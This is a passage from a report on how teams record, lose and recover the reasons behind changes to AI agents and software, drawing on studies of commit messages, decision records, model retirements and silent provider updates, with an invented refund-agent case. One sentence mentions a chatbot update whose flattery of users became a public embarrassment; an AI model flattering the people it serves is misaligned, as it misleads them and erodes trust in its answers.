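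Shipman and Marshall (1999), in *Formality Considered Harmful*, find the same difficulty in many kinds of interactive software. They attribute it to users' "unwillingness or inability" to make the structure, content or procedures of their work explicit. Inability is the harder problem, because a manager can reward or instruct an unwilling engineer, but neither will help an engineer state an assumption they have never noticed making. Shipman and Marshall suggest letting people add structure gradually, with help from the software. They accept that every computer system needs some formal structure, and ask designers to match the amount to the users' goals and situation. An ADR is a fair compromise by this standard, since it consists of ordinary prose under a few headings.

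Shipman and Marshall argue from their experience with such systems, not from a controlled comparison. The case for notations was no better supported at the time. A 1994 survey by Buckingham Shum and Hammond found comparatively weak evidence that systems for recording arguments were usable or useful, given how much effort researchers had put into building them.

### Getting the benefit on the same day

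Supporters of IBIS had one encouraging result from industry, a field study at the computer company NCR, published by Conklin and Yakemovic (1991) in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*. The study involved gIBIS, a prototype that let users build an IBIS discussion on screen as a network of linked notes. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin, later called the trial a "limited success", but it persuaded them that people could overcome the difficulties of the notation. The study is useful evidence because the users had real work to do, though it is a single case and Conklin had helped to develop the software.

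Conklin and others later sold a commercial version called QuestMap. A few organisations used it heavily, one of them for about a decade, but it did not survive in the market. Its successor, Compendium, had more than 3,500 downloads by 2005, and its users had applied it to over 100 projects in ten years.

Compendium's developers answer Grudin's objection by trying to make recording reasons useful straight away to the people doing it, as well as to later readers. One person draws the discussion as an IBIS map on a screen that everyone in the meeting can see. The mapping slows the meeting down, which the developers say is often an improvement. Participants can see that their points have been recorded correctly, and disagreements become less personal. After a while, people are unhappy if their contributions are left off the map.

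This takes skill. Two-day courses were available, but by no means everyone who attended one went on to use the method at work. Buckingham Shum and colleagues also say that the evidence for their approach is often anecdotal. It seems best suited to difficult decisions that a group has to discuss anyway, such as whether an agent should be able to make payments at all. Most changes to an agent are smaller, and one person may make them without a meeting. The three people at the lamp shop changed the agent without consulting one another. If the support manager and the payments engineer had met for half an hour, they might well have prevented the bad refund, but mostly by talking rather than by recording their reasons.

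Buckingham Shum and colleagues reject filming every meeting or keeping every chat message, because the result would not be a usable archive. Recording this way takes participants almost no effort, but readers then have to search hours of talk for a reason that a writer could have noted down. Automatic capture would be attractive if software could do that search well.

### A box labelled "why"

Most teams already have an easier way to record reasons, because their software prompts them for a short message whenever they save a change. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (Ma and Lopes, 2023) tested whether slightly altering the message box would lead people to record more reasons. The participants were students at the University of California, Irvine, building a web search engine. Their class had more than 120 students in 48 groups, and there was no time to teach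 them how to write good messages.

GitHub Desktop, a program for saving changes to code, normally requires a summary and offers an optional description. Ma and Lopes relabelled the two boxes "what" and "why" and made the second compulsory. They asked the odd-numbered groups to use this version and the even-numbered groups to use the official one, without telling anyone how the two differed. Some students typed their messages at the command line instead. Ma and Lopes then classified 801 messages by whether they meaningfully described the change and gave a reason for it:

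| Tool | Messages | Gave both content and reason | Gave no reason | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 105 | 27.6% | 67.6% | 5 words |
| Official application | 571 | 17.2% | 81.1% | 4 words |
| Modified application | 125 | 76.0% | 23.2% | 16 words |

The difference is large, and the extra effort looks small. The typical message grew by about a dozen words, which take well under a minute to type, although Ma and Lopes did not time anyone. The students' marks depended on how many messages they wrote, not their quality, so they had no obvious reason to try harder with one tool than another.

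But the comparison is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Ma and Lopes encouraged students to use their group's tool but did not require it. Although they asked half the groups to use the modified version, only 125 of the 801 messages came from it. The students who followed the request may have been more conscientious to begin with. Many messages were also too short to classify easily.

For an incident review, the bigger problem is that a message could count as giving a reason while saying very little. "Fix some bug" and "fixed indexer" both counted, but an investigator could not learn from either which problem the author had in mind or what the author expected to happen. Nearly a quarter of the messages from the modified application contained no reason at all, even though it would not accept an empty box. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt makes people write more and some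 evidence that it makes them write reasons, but it does not show that those reasons would help anyone months later.

How the box is worded may matter as much as whether it exists. A payments engineer asked "Why?" will probably write "to reduce the approval queue", but would be more likely to mention the photograph if asked "What must stay true for this to be safe?" Nobody appears to have tested such a question on people who change AI agents.

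### Which reasons to keep

A team can also reduce the work by recording less. In *The value of design rationale information*, Davide Falessi and four colleagues propose that a team first decide which jobs need support, and then record only the kinds of information that people doing those jobs will probably need. They accept that complete documentation could help with many jobs, such as a major redesign or working out what else a change will affect, but they think it takes too much work to write, maintain and read for companies to produce it systematically.

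The evidence comes from two controlled experiments with 75 master's students in total. Keeping only what readers needed at least half of the time cut the documentation by about half.

Halving the number of items may not halve the work, because the remaining items may be the slowest to write and somebody has to decide in advance which to keep. Students may also need different information than engineers who know a system well.

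The half-the-time rule has a more basic fault when used for investigating failures, because it ignores how much an item is worth on the rare occasion when someone needs it. Suppose the sentence about the photograph in ADR 14 took 20 seconds to write, and there was a 1 in 200 chance that an investigator would need it, in which case it would save eight hours. Multiplying that chance by the eight hours gives an expected saving of 144 seconds, about seven times as long as the sentence took to write, so a team that used this calculation would keep it.

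### A break-even test

Burge noted in 2008 that researchers still didn't know whether the value of recorded reasons would justify the cost of collecting them. No general answer has emerged, but a team can make a rough estimate for itself. If it counts only the time of its investigators, recording reasons pays when

N × c < I × p × a × h

The left side is the hours that people spend writing in a year, and the right side is the hours that investigators save. Here are the inputs with invented values for a company rather larger than the lamp shop:

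| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Changes a year | 400 |
| c | Time to record the reasons for one change | 10 minutes |
| I | Incidents a year | 12 |
| p | Share of incidents in which the investigator looks for a reason | 0.5 |
| a | Share of those searches that the notes answer | 0.41 |
| h | Hours saved by each answer | 8 |

The value of *a* is only a placeholder because it comes from Karsenty's designers, who were reusing an old design rather than investigating a failure.

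Writing 400 notes takes 67 hours and saves about 20 (12 × 0.5 × 0.41 × 8), so the company loses 47 hours a year. Even if the notes answered every question that investigators asked, they would save only 48 hours, which is still less than the 67 spent writing them. With a saving of 20 hours, writing all 400 notes would save time overall only if each took less than three minutes.

Now suppose that the company records reasons only for the 60 riskiest changes, and that these account for 80% of the saving:

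| Changes recorded | Hours of writing | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 67 | 20 |
| The 60 riskiest | 10 | 16 |
| The other 340 | 57 | 4 |

The selective plan comes out six hours ahead. The other 340 changes don't justify a ten-minute note each, but they may justify a sentence. They would break even at about 40 seconds each, which is roughly how long a compulsory box labelled "why" might take to fill in. That optimistically assumes a sentence would answer as many questions as a full note.

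The result depends on whether the company can tell which changes are risky. Sixty changes picked at random would account for about 15% of the saving, so ten hours of writing would save only three hours. To break even, the chosen 60 must account for just over half of the saving. The lamp shop's staff would surely have put the new refund limit and the model swap on their list, but they might have left out the line deleted from a prompt. In that case, the shop would have learned about the false assumption about photographs from the engineer's note on the limit, but it would not have had the support manager's reason for deleting the line, which it needed to choose a repair.

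The hours saved by each answer, *h*, matter just as much, and they depend mostly on whether the person who made the change is still available to ask. If that person sits across the room, a note might save 15 minutes, and the 60 notes would save half an hour a year in total. If that person has left and the investigator would need three working days to work out the reason, *h* is 24. The selective plan then saves 47 hours for ten hours of writing, and even recording everything saves almost as much time as it takes, with 59 hours saved for 67 spent. Companies with high staff turnover, or with agents that depend on outside contractors, should therefore find the practice more worthwhile than a small, stable team would.

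An overall gain also doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the notes. Grudin asks whether a program is worthwhile if each member of a group spends an hour a week on it and it saves one person an hour, and whether the answer changes if that person is a vice-president. An hour of an investigator's time while an agent is malfunctioning may likewise be worth several hours at a quieter time. But engineers will still see the time they spend writing notes as their own loss unless their manager counts it as part of the job.

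### Severe harm and prevention

The formula covers only investigators' time. It leaves out money an agent pays out wrongly, injuries, lost customers and lawsuits. For an agent that can do serious damage, these could easily outweigh everything in the calculation.

Suppose that an hour of staff time costs $60. The 47 hours that the company loses by recording every change then cost about $2,800. If the worst plausible failure would cost $100,000, the notes would have to reduce its yearly probability by 2.8 percentage points to break even, which is a lot to expect. If it would cost $10 million, a reduction of about 0.028 percentage points would be enough. No company could measure an effect that small, so it could not tell whether its notes were worth the time. When the stakes are high, the company therefore has to rely on judgement, and the formula is useful mainly for showing how small the disputed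 effect is.

The other large omission is any benefit that comes before an incident. Fischer and colleagues value recorded reasons because they help with maintenance, redesign and reuse, and because writing them makes designers reflect critically on their work. Buckingham Shum and colleagues give a small worked example of such reflection. An analyst tries to argue in writing that a personnel system will show data only to human resources staff. The argument fails because nothing in the design establishes that the users are human resources staff, so the analyst adds a login and a check on each user's permissions before any data has leaked.

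If the company's average incident takes 20 hours to investigate and clean up, the notes on all 400 changes would need to prevent only two or three incidents a year, or about one for every 160 notes, to save as much time as they take. No study has measured how often notes on changes to AI agents expose a mistake in time to prevent an incident, but one in 160 seems plausible.

Writing down an assumption doesn't always reveal that it's wrong. The payments engineer could have written that the agent asks for a photograph and gone on believing it. Somebody would have had to check the sentence against the current prompt, and the cost of the record should include that person's time. If the check takes two minutes for each of the 60 riskiest changes, it adds two hours a year. The company would still benefit overall, and the check would have caught the lamp shop's mistake on 10 March, more than three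 weeks before the customer wrote in.

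## How often are reasons recorded today, and how long do they stay valid?

A team deciding whether written reasons are worth the effort may already have some in the short messages its developers attach to their changes. Companies rarely publish these messages for the agents they run, but anyone can read them in public software projects. Since 2024, several researchers have searched those projects for the reasons behind changes to prompts and have found few. The facts behind a reason may also have changed by the time an investigator reads it, which may be months after it was written.

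### Prompts in public projects

Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, started with an existing collection of 61,448 prompts from Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software. They removed prompts that were empty, very short or not in English, and kept only projects with at least 50 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), ten contributors and six months of activity. They then compared successive versions of each file's prompts up to 1 August 2024 and found 1,262 changes in 243 projects.

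The dataset contained 931 commit messages. A language model picked out those that mentioned a change to a prompt, and the researchers sorted these by hand:

| Commit message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the prompt change | 727 | 78.1% |
| General, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts" | 142 | 15.3% |
| Specific, such as "Fix context position in Llama2 QA prompt" | 62 | 6.7% |

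Tafreshipour and colleagues report that developers documented 21.9% of prompt changes, which is the sum of the last two rows. That figure is generous because it includes messages like "Tweak prompts", which add nothing to the change record. Even a specific message may not include a reason. In the one about context position, the developer stated what was fixed but not what had gone wrong. So at most 6.7% of the messages both mentioned a prompt change and explained it.

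The true share of explained changes could be higher. About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt added a feature, and a message that explains the feature may also explain the new wording without mentioning it. Reasons are often scattered, so some developers will have given theirs in a discussion or another document. But an investigator who has only the commit message will usually learn very little.

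A clear statement of an edit's purpose is also a poor guide to what the edit did. In seven projects, Tafreshipour and colleagues were able to run the prompt before and after a documented change. The model's responses changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results suggest that a change's effect should be tested even when its purpose is documented.

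### Instruction files for coding agents

These data end before files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md became common. Developers use these files to give coding agents standing instructions, so they serve much the same purpose as the refund agent's system prompt.

Many agent instruction files hardly change. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 AGENTS.md files and found that developers had never changed half of them. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), about four in ten files had been modified only once. *Agent READMEs* (2025), by contrast, concludes that developers actively maintain them. These findings can all be true if developers neglect some files and edit others often.

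When developers do make a change, their messages can describe it precisely without explaining why it was made. For example, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* quotes the message "AI support: Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". An investigator would want to know whether that script was slow, broken or capable of doing damage.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, searched the instruction files themselves for reasons. Of 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects, only 0.9% contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". The search would have missed reasons worded differently, and it did not cover commit messages or system prompts. Still, the figure is so low that a search with better keywords would probably still find few reasons.

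Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, looked for the reasons behind 1,540 changes to the rules that developers write for AI coding tools. They checked the commit message, the rule's text and the other files changed at the same time, and identified a reason for 511 changes, about a third. They accepted a reason only when the message or the other files clearly supported it, but they could infer it from those files even if no developer had written it down. The share of changes with a *recorded* reason must therefore be smaller than a third, though the study does not show by how much.

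The reasons Cai and colleagues identified differ sharply from those developers report. Only 6% of the 511 changes corrected a mistake by the AI, yet 78% of the 99 developers in their survey named such mistakes as a trigger for changing rules. The researchers suggest that developers remember frustrating errors. The survey question also allowed several answers, so a developer who had made one correction among fifty edits could still choose mistakes. Many corrections may also be among the 1,029 changes with no identifiable reason, since someone fixing a misbehaving agent in a hurry may well write a poor message. That gap would be unfortunate for investigators, because corrections show what has gone wrong before.

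### Messages about bug fixes

Commit messages in ordinary software have similar weaknesses. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance*, reviewed 97 studies from 2004 to May 2025 that used commit messages in work on bugs. They conclude that the messages are important for this work but often fail to convey the intent of a change. They do not combine the studies to estimate how often this happens.

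The reported benefits mostly concern automated tools. Programs that predict which changes contain bugs are more accurate when they have both the message and the altered code, and less accurate when the messages are short or noisy. This is good evidence that messages can contain useful information missing from the code, but weaker evidence that reading them would help a person find a fault sooner, because few of the 97 studies were controlled experiments.

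### Model swaps and threshold changes

Developers sometimes replace a model because its provider is about to shut it down, or already has. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits that moved away from retired models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official announcement. Of the moves away from models that have been shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date.

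The reason for abandoning the old model is usually clear in these commits because Kim searched for messages that named a retired model together with words such as "deprecated" or "shutdown". The results therefore cannot show how often developers explain a model swap in general. The messages contain much less about why the new model was a good choice. About 13% mention cost and 4.5% mention an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. These figures are rough, because Kim counted keywords and only 62% of a hand-checked sample were genuine moves away from a retired model. The lamp shop's engineer, who tried the new model on 300 old conversations and noted the result, was unusually careful by this standard.

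Once a provider retires a model, every request to it fails, so investigators also lose their best alternative to written reasons, which is testing the old model. The lamp shop's investigator could replay the customer's message with the old model because it was still available in April. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models, including later versions such as 3.7, between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. If the shop's old model had been retired before the investigation, the notes and logs from March might have been the only evidence of how it behaved.

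No study appears to have counted how often teams explain threshold changes. The closest figure is Kim's finding that 7.5% of the messages mention a change to a parameter, such as the maximum length of a response. In some of these cases, the new model rejected the old setting, so the developers had to change it. Their messages are little evidence of how people record a voluntary decision, such as raising a refund limit.

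### When the provider changes the model

A customer can also get a different model without doing anything. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes moving aliases such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point to a newer version, from snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refer to one fixed version. Software that uses an alias may start to behave differently although nobody has edited its code. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) likewise notes that providers can update a model without changing the address to which customers send their requests. In such cases, the customer's change record contains neither the change nor a reason for it.

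Public documents often don't fill this gap. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) assessed what nine providers disclose about changes to their models after release. All nine offered model names with a date or other version label, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while using it for several successive versions of the model.

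Using a snapshot solves only part of the problem, because a provider can also alter its own system prompt, its safety filters or the rules that route requests to different models. Abraham and Bucknall count these changes as silent updates if they affect users and the provider does not disclose them. They worked from public information, so they could not determine how many such changes providers had made.

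Outsiders can detect some model changes by measurement. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to its next token. They found 37 suspected changes. This method gives customers an approximate date for a change, which can help them match it to a failure, but it can't reveal why the provider made the change.

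The provider's staff may have recorded their reasons well, but a customer can't read their notes or call them into a post-mortem. A provider also has motives for keeping the reasons private, since they might reveal its costs or help people get round a safety filter. OpenAI explained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o only after the model's flattery had become a public embarrassment, and few updates attract that much attention. The customer can still record which model name it used, why it chose an alias or a snapshot, and when it first noticed a difference.

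### How a sound reason goes out of date

A reason can be correct when someone writes it and become wrong later. The payments engineer's belief about photographs, by contrast, was already false on 10 March. The refund agent's reasons could become outdated in three ways.

A recorded reason can stop being valid because circumstances change. According to ADR 14, the engineer's record of the new refund limit, staff take two days to approve a refund. Suppose the shop hires more staff in May and approval now takes an hour. Most of the case for a $200 limit has gone, although nobody has changed the agent. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with the instruction "Use print() for progress messages". The instruction is worded as a command, but it records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. If the code changes and the instruction doesn't,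 an agent will tend to keep obeying it.

A reason may also stop being valid when someone changes a decision it depends on. The support manager's reason for removing the request for photographs stayed valid for only a week, until the payments engineer raised the $50 limit without knowing that another decision depended on it.

Finally, the team may replace the model that the reason was written for. In the invented tests on the refund agent, after the manager deleted the instruction, the old model still asked for a photograph more than half the time, but the new one hardly ever did. On 3 March the manager could truthfully have written, "The agent usually asks for a photograph anyway," but from 17 March that would have been false. Anthropic wrote its length limit for one Claude model but also applied it to two others, which shows how easily an instruction can end up in use on models that its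 reason doesn't cover.

Kim's data suggest that this happens often. In 93% of the migrations from retired models, developers simply changed the model's name in the code, and only 8% of the wider set of commits changed a prompt. Many of the old prompts probably worked well with the new model, but any reasons for their wording came from experience with a model the developers could no longer use.

A team can discover a reversed decision or a new model by comparing its notes with the change record. Changed circumstances, such as the hiring of more staff, are harder to catch because they leave no entry in the agent's history. Setting a review date helps the team catch them. ADR 14 schedules a review of the total cost of false claims for the end of April, and the reviewer could also check the two-day queue then.

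No study seems to have measured how long written reasons stay valid. Chakrabarti instead estimates how quickly people forget reasons that nobody wrote down. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely developers were to delete it. Chakrabarti interprets this as people leaving an instruction alone when they no longer know what it is for. On this interpretation, half of the unwritten reasons are lost after 3.1 further commits to the file.

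The estimate depends heavily on the interpretation, since Chakrabarti did not ask any developers what they remembered. Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did, which gives the interpretation some support, though they may just feel freer to remove their own work. Three commits can take an afternoon or a year, so the figure can't be used to set a deadline for writing a note.

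### Reversed decisions in 1,060 records

The best evidence on reversed decisions comes from *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026), which collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 public projects. It calls an earlier decision a *premise* of a later one if reversing the earlier decision would mean the later one had to be reviewed. In GOV.UK's Content Publisher, for example, ADR 9 records the decision to store every revision of a document in the application's own database. This makes sense only because of the decision in ADR 2 to keep data locally, but ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2.

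Two language models independently labelled the premises of 60 architecture decision records (ADRs). They agreed on 61 premises, and for 58 of these they also agreed on whether the later record referred to the earlier one. The later record did not refer to the earlier one in 16 of the 58 cases (28%). A person who had not seen the models' labels checked 32 premises and agreed with the models on 30.

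The 28% is approximate. When the researchers removed one example from the labelling instructions and repeated the exercise, 4 of the 16 unstated premises were no longer counted. But two-thirds of the 60 ADRs contained an explicit link to an earlier record that looked like a premise, compared with about 15% of the whole collection, so unstated premises may be more common among ADRs generally.

Sandulu and colleagues then checked 66 decisions that the projects had reversed for other records that depended on them but still counted as accepted. By following explicit links, they found six dependent records, one of which was out of date. They searched for unlinked records in only 30 of the 66 cases. In those 30, both models identified the same outdated record, which used a storage key format that a later decision had replaced, and one model identified another. The total is therefore two or three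 outdated records.

Among projects that keep ADRs, formal reversals seem to leave few obviously outdated records behind, which is some evidence against the idea that old records are full of outdated reasoning. But the real number of outdated records is probably higher, because the search for unlinked records skipped more than half of the reversals and left out any record written after the replacement decision.

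The study also covers only one kind of decay, and only where both decisions have an ADR. It would have missed the support manager's outdated reason even if the manager had recorded it in an ADR, because the $50 limit it depended on was a setting with no ADR. A faster approval queue would not count as a reversed decision either. ADRs usually concern a system's basic structure, which teams have good reason to keep stable. People change prompts and limits more casually, so the reasons for them may well go out of date sooner.

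### An old reason as evidence

Outdated reasons are hazardous because the people who maintain an agent may act on them. In one of Chakrabarti's experiments, AI agents maintained short prompts using comments that explained each instruction. When the agents instead read comments from unrelated tasks, they made the prompts just as short, but the share of the task's requirements that the model met was 5.1 percentage points lower. Outdated comments are a less extreme case than comments from another task, but they pose the same kind of danger.

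An investigator has a different use for the note. The question is what its author believed when making the change, and a belief that has since become false is still what the author believed. The investigator can compare each statement with the facts on two dates:

| Statement in the notes | Written | True then? | True on 2 April? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff look at every claim over $50. | 3 March | Yes | No |
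| The agent always sees a photograph first. | 10 March | No | No |
| The new model did just as well on 300 conversations from February. | 17 March | Yes | Yes |

The false statements need different remedies. The manager's note was true until someone else changed the limit, so checking it on 3 March would have found nothing wrong. The shop needs a way to warn people before a setting they rely on changes. The engineer's statement was false from the start, and checking it against the current prompt would have caught the error. The note about the February conversations is still true, although those conversations were a poor test.

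None of this works if someone has edited the original notes. Suppose the shop keeps its reasons on a shared page, and on 20 March a colleague corrects the manager's entry to say that staff look at every claim over $200. The page is now accurate, but the edit has erased the evidence that the $200 limit was an accident. An investigator who reads the page in April will think the manager knowingly let the agent pay up to $200 without a photograph, and may conclude that the shop had accepted the risk.

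A missing date causes a similar problem. Without it, the investigator can't tell whether the manager wrote the original sentence after 10 March and overlooked the new limit, or wrote it earlier and could not have known about the limit. If the manager wrote it after the customer returned the lamp, hindsight may have shaped it, as it shaped the answers of Fischhoff's students. Software should therefore add the date automatically. Some version-control programs let authors set the date of a change themselves, so the time a shared server received the note is more reliable evidence.

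These requirements take little work to meet. Future investigations don't require anyone to revise old notes. The people who maintain the agent need to know which notes no longer apply, but a mark beside the old text, such as an ADR's status, is enough. Teams sometimes forget even that. In 7 of the 66 reversals that Sandulu and colleagues found, the old record's status did not show that another decision had replaced it, and only a link between the two records did. A maintainer who opened one of those seven records by itself could easily have thought the decision was still in force.

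## Can AI systems write or recover the reasons?

Since people write down so few reasons, a team might use software to find or record them. A language model can search old documents for reasons people gave, or draft a note when someone makes a change. If an AI agent made the change, the team can also keep a transcript of its work. The reason comes from a different source in each case, and the source matters more to an investigator than how well the note is written.

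### Searching old documents

Argus, the tool that recovers reasons from project documents, grew out of a study of where developers record those reasons. Sun and colleagues collected the documents linked to 63 commits in five public Java projects, including commit messages, code comments, bug reports and pull requests (pages where developers propose and discuss a change). Only 253 of the 2,602 relevant sentences gave any part of a rationale, and no single type of document covered every part.

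Commit messages nearly always stated the goal of a change, but only 10 of the 63 explained why it was needed. For another 24, that explanation appeared only in other documents. One message in OkHttp, a networking library, states that the project is dropping support for a feature called ALPN. Two bug reports give the reason, a fault in Android 4.4 that could crash apps, and one also lists workarounds the developers considered.

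Argus gathers the documents linked to a commit, picks out sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, and writes a short summary of each. Sun and colleagues tested it on 50 of the commits, which two people had already labelled by hand. They measured *precision*, the share of the tool's labels that were correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct labels that the tool found:

| Part of the rationale | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed | Precision | Recall |
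|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 105 | 32 | 5 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 51 | 79 | 5 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 8 | 44 | 2 | 15.4% | 80.0% |
| All three | 164 | 155 | 12 | 51.4% | 93.2% |

Argus therefore misses few relevant sentences, but almost half of the sentences it picks out are irrelevant. That is reasonable for a search tool, because an investigator can discard an irrelevant sentence but can't use one they never see. It is worse for a tool that then writes a summary, because the irrelevant sentences go into the summary too.

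Newer models were less precise when given the same instructions. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 42.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 29.4%, compared with 51.4% for the older o4-mini. Sun and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may mistake sentences that only describe the code for reasons. Instructions tailored to each model raised precision to 52.4% for GPT-5.2 and 32.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models released since then may do better.

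A model can't find a reason in records that don't contain it. For 29 of the 63 commits, the researchers found no statement of need in any document they searched. They left out chat and meeting records, which were not consistently available. At a company like the lamp shop, those may be the only records that mention a reason.

### What the programmers' ratings measure

Twelve Java programmers then judged Argus's summaries of unfamiliar commits. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reason for the change, and in 30 of 35 they agreed it could save effort. Half of the programmers thought such summaries would be useful for diagnosing or fixing bugs.

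These ratings don't show that the summaries would help anyone investigate a failure faster or more accurately. Sun and colleagues did not time the programmers, compare them with a group that had no summaries, or ask them questions with known answers. The programmers saw the commit message, the changed code and the summary, but not the documents that Argus had used. One programmer noticed a summary that conflicted with the code, but they had no good way to detect a false reason that fitted the code, and might well have rated it as useful.

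### Drafting a note at the time of the change

If a model drafts the note on the day of a change, the engineer who made the change is available to correct it. The draft also reduces the effort that makes engineers reluctant to write notes. But a model can draft a convincing note from very little information, so the engineer may approve reasons they never had.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, gave five models 100 design problems from public forums and code projects, along with the decisions people had made, and asked for the reasons. The models reproduced 63% to 72% of the arguments human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. The researchers judged most of the unmatched arguments helpful, and at most 3.2% of the arguments potentially misleading.

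That is a good result for a designer, who can use a sound argument whoever thinks of it, but an argument that nobody at the company considered gives an investigator a false record. The models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. A better model would probably give better arguments, but that alone would not show which ones the engineers had in mind.

A model can draft a more realistic decision record if it sees earlier ones from the same project. In *Context Matters*, Gupta, Dhar and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,500 architecture decision records from 750 projects. They gave each model a record's title and asked it to write the rest. The drafts were closer to the human versions when the model also saw the project's earlier records, and the latest three to five worked about as well as the full history. The drafts also became shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged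 1,123 tokens without earlier records and 680 with the last three, compared with 527 for the human records.

The scores in this experiment measure similarity to the human text, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a closer match is not necessarily a better record. A close match may also be untrue. Suppose one of the lamp shop's earlier ADRs had mentioned that the refund agent asks for a photograph. A model drafting ADR 14, the record of the new $200 limit, might repeat that detail under "Context". If the payments engineer had never thought about photographs but approved the draft anyway, an investigator would later have good written evidence that someone had them in mind when the limit was changed, although nobody had.

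### Asking the engineer instead

Software can avoid this problem by prompting engineers for the reason instead of supplying it. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a system that engineers use before anyone writes code. It turns a client's brief into a statement of work, guides the engineer through each field of the architecture decision records (ADRs), and has a component that challenges the engineer's assumptions. The engineer is meant to make the decisions and defend them.

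At the lamp shop, such a system might have asked on 10 March what stops the agent from paying a false claim of $180. The payments engineer would probably have answered that the agent always sees a photograph. The answer would have recorded the assumption in the engineer's own words, and someone could have checked it against the prompt.

However, no one has shown that the questions work. Krijgsman and colleagues switched off the questioning component in all their experiments because it needs a person to answer, and they left user studies for later. They tested only how well the rest of the system generates documents.

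In one of these tests, researchers took ten ADRs from Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft software project, and gave Sdlicit only the original problem descriptions. Another model compared the results with the real records. It judged that four decisions matched and that the other six were different but justifiable. Sdlicit's alternatives diverged from the recorded ones in eight cases and partly overlapped in two. They diverged for three of the four matching decisions. So a model that correctly infers a team's decision may still be wrong about which alternatives the team rejected.

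### Checking a note against the system

A model could also check whether code follows the decisions people have recorded. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to do this for 980 ADR files across 109 projects. On a sample of 305 decisions that people also checked, the best model was right 91% of the time.

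The models did best when a decision was explicit and visible in the code. The researchers analysed 92 decisions from the sample that models had misjudged, and 42% of these concerned infrastructure or deployment, such as cloud service settings. Other errors arose because a decision depended on knowledge that the code did not contain. The models could answer that the code was insufficient, but the best one gave this answer in only 69% of the cases where it was correct, and gave an unsupported verdict in the rest.

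Some of these errors might disappear if a model had more to read, since Su and colleagues gave the models only extracts from source code. Practitioners report similar trouble with design work in general. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 65 of them, and one limitation they named was that a model's help depends on the project's context.

Some statements in the "Context" section of ADR 14 would be easier for such a checker to test than others. A model with access to the current prompt could easily discover that the agent no longer asks for a photograph. It would need access to a separate system to confirm that the payment software allows only one limit for all products. It might find no record anywhere that the shop's staff take two days to approve a refund. A checker that reads only the prompt should therefore report the statement about the photograph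 as false and the other two as unchecked.

### Keeping the agent's transcript

Developers now often ask AI agents to change code, and several tools keep the conversation. Entire, the source of the data in *SWE-chat* (2026), stores the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and reasoning, and its tool calls in the same repository as the code. Git-ai links each AI-written line to the agent, the model and the original conversation, according to *Lore* (2026). *TraceCoder* (2026) instead keeps a history of each code snippet, including the test failures that led an agent to revise it. Failed tests are especially good evidence because an investigator can often rerun them.

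Some teams make such records compulsory. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for a fusion-energy program at Idaho National Laboratory. Each change must come with a readable log of the AI session and a link to a page that gives the change's intent, design rationale and expected impact, so the log supplements the written reasons.

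The most valuable part of a transcript may be what the person typed. If the payments engineer had asked a coding agent to raise the limit, they might have written, "Make it 200, the queue is awful and it checks photos anyway." The transcript would then have recorded the false assumption without any extra work. But if the engineer had typed only "Set the refund limit to $200", the transcript would not have included their reason, however long the agent's reply was.

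Long transcripts are hard to search, which was also the objection to filming every design meeting. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) reports search tests from the development of Rekal, a tool that links agent sessions to commits. Each search scored 1 if the right session came first in the results, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, and the scores were averaged. A word search of one project's raw transcripts averaged 0.005, the same as if the right session had come 200th every time. Splitting the transcripts into separate turns and using better search methods raised the average to about 0.31, close to the score for coming third every time.

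Rekal answers "why" questions by collecting remarks about a decision from several sessions and writing an account that cites the turn and commit for each claim. On one software system these accounts scored 0.83 out of 1. This result is encouraging, but Guo used only one judge and 15 questions of all kinds per project. The judge rated whether the collected material was sufficient to answer the question, not whether the answer was true.

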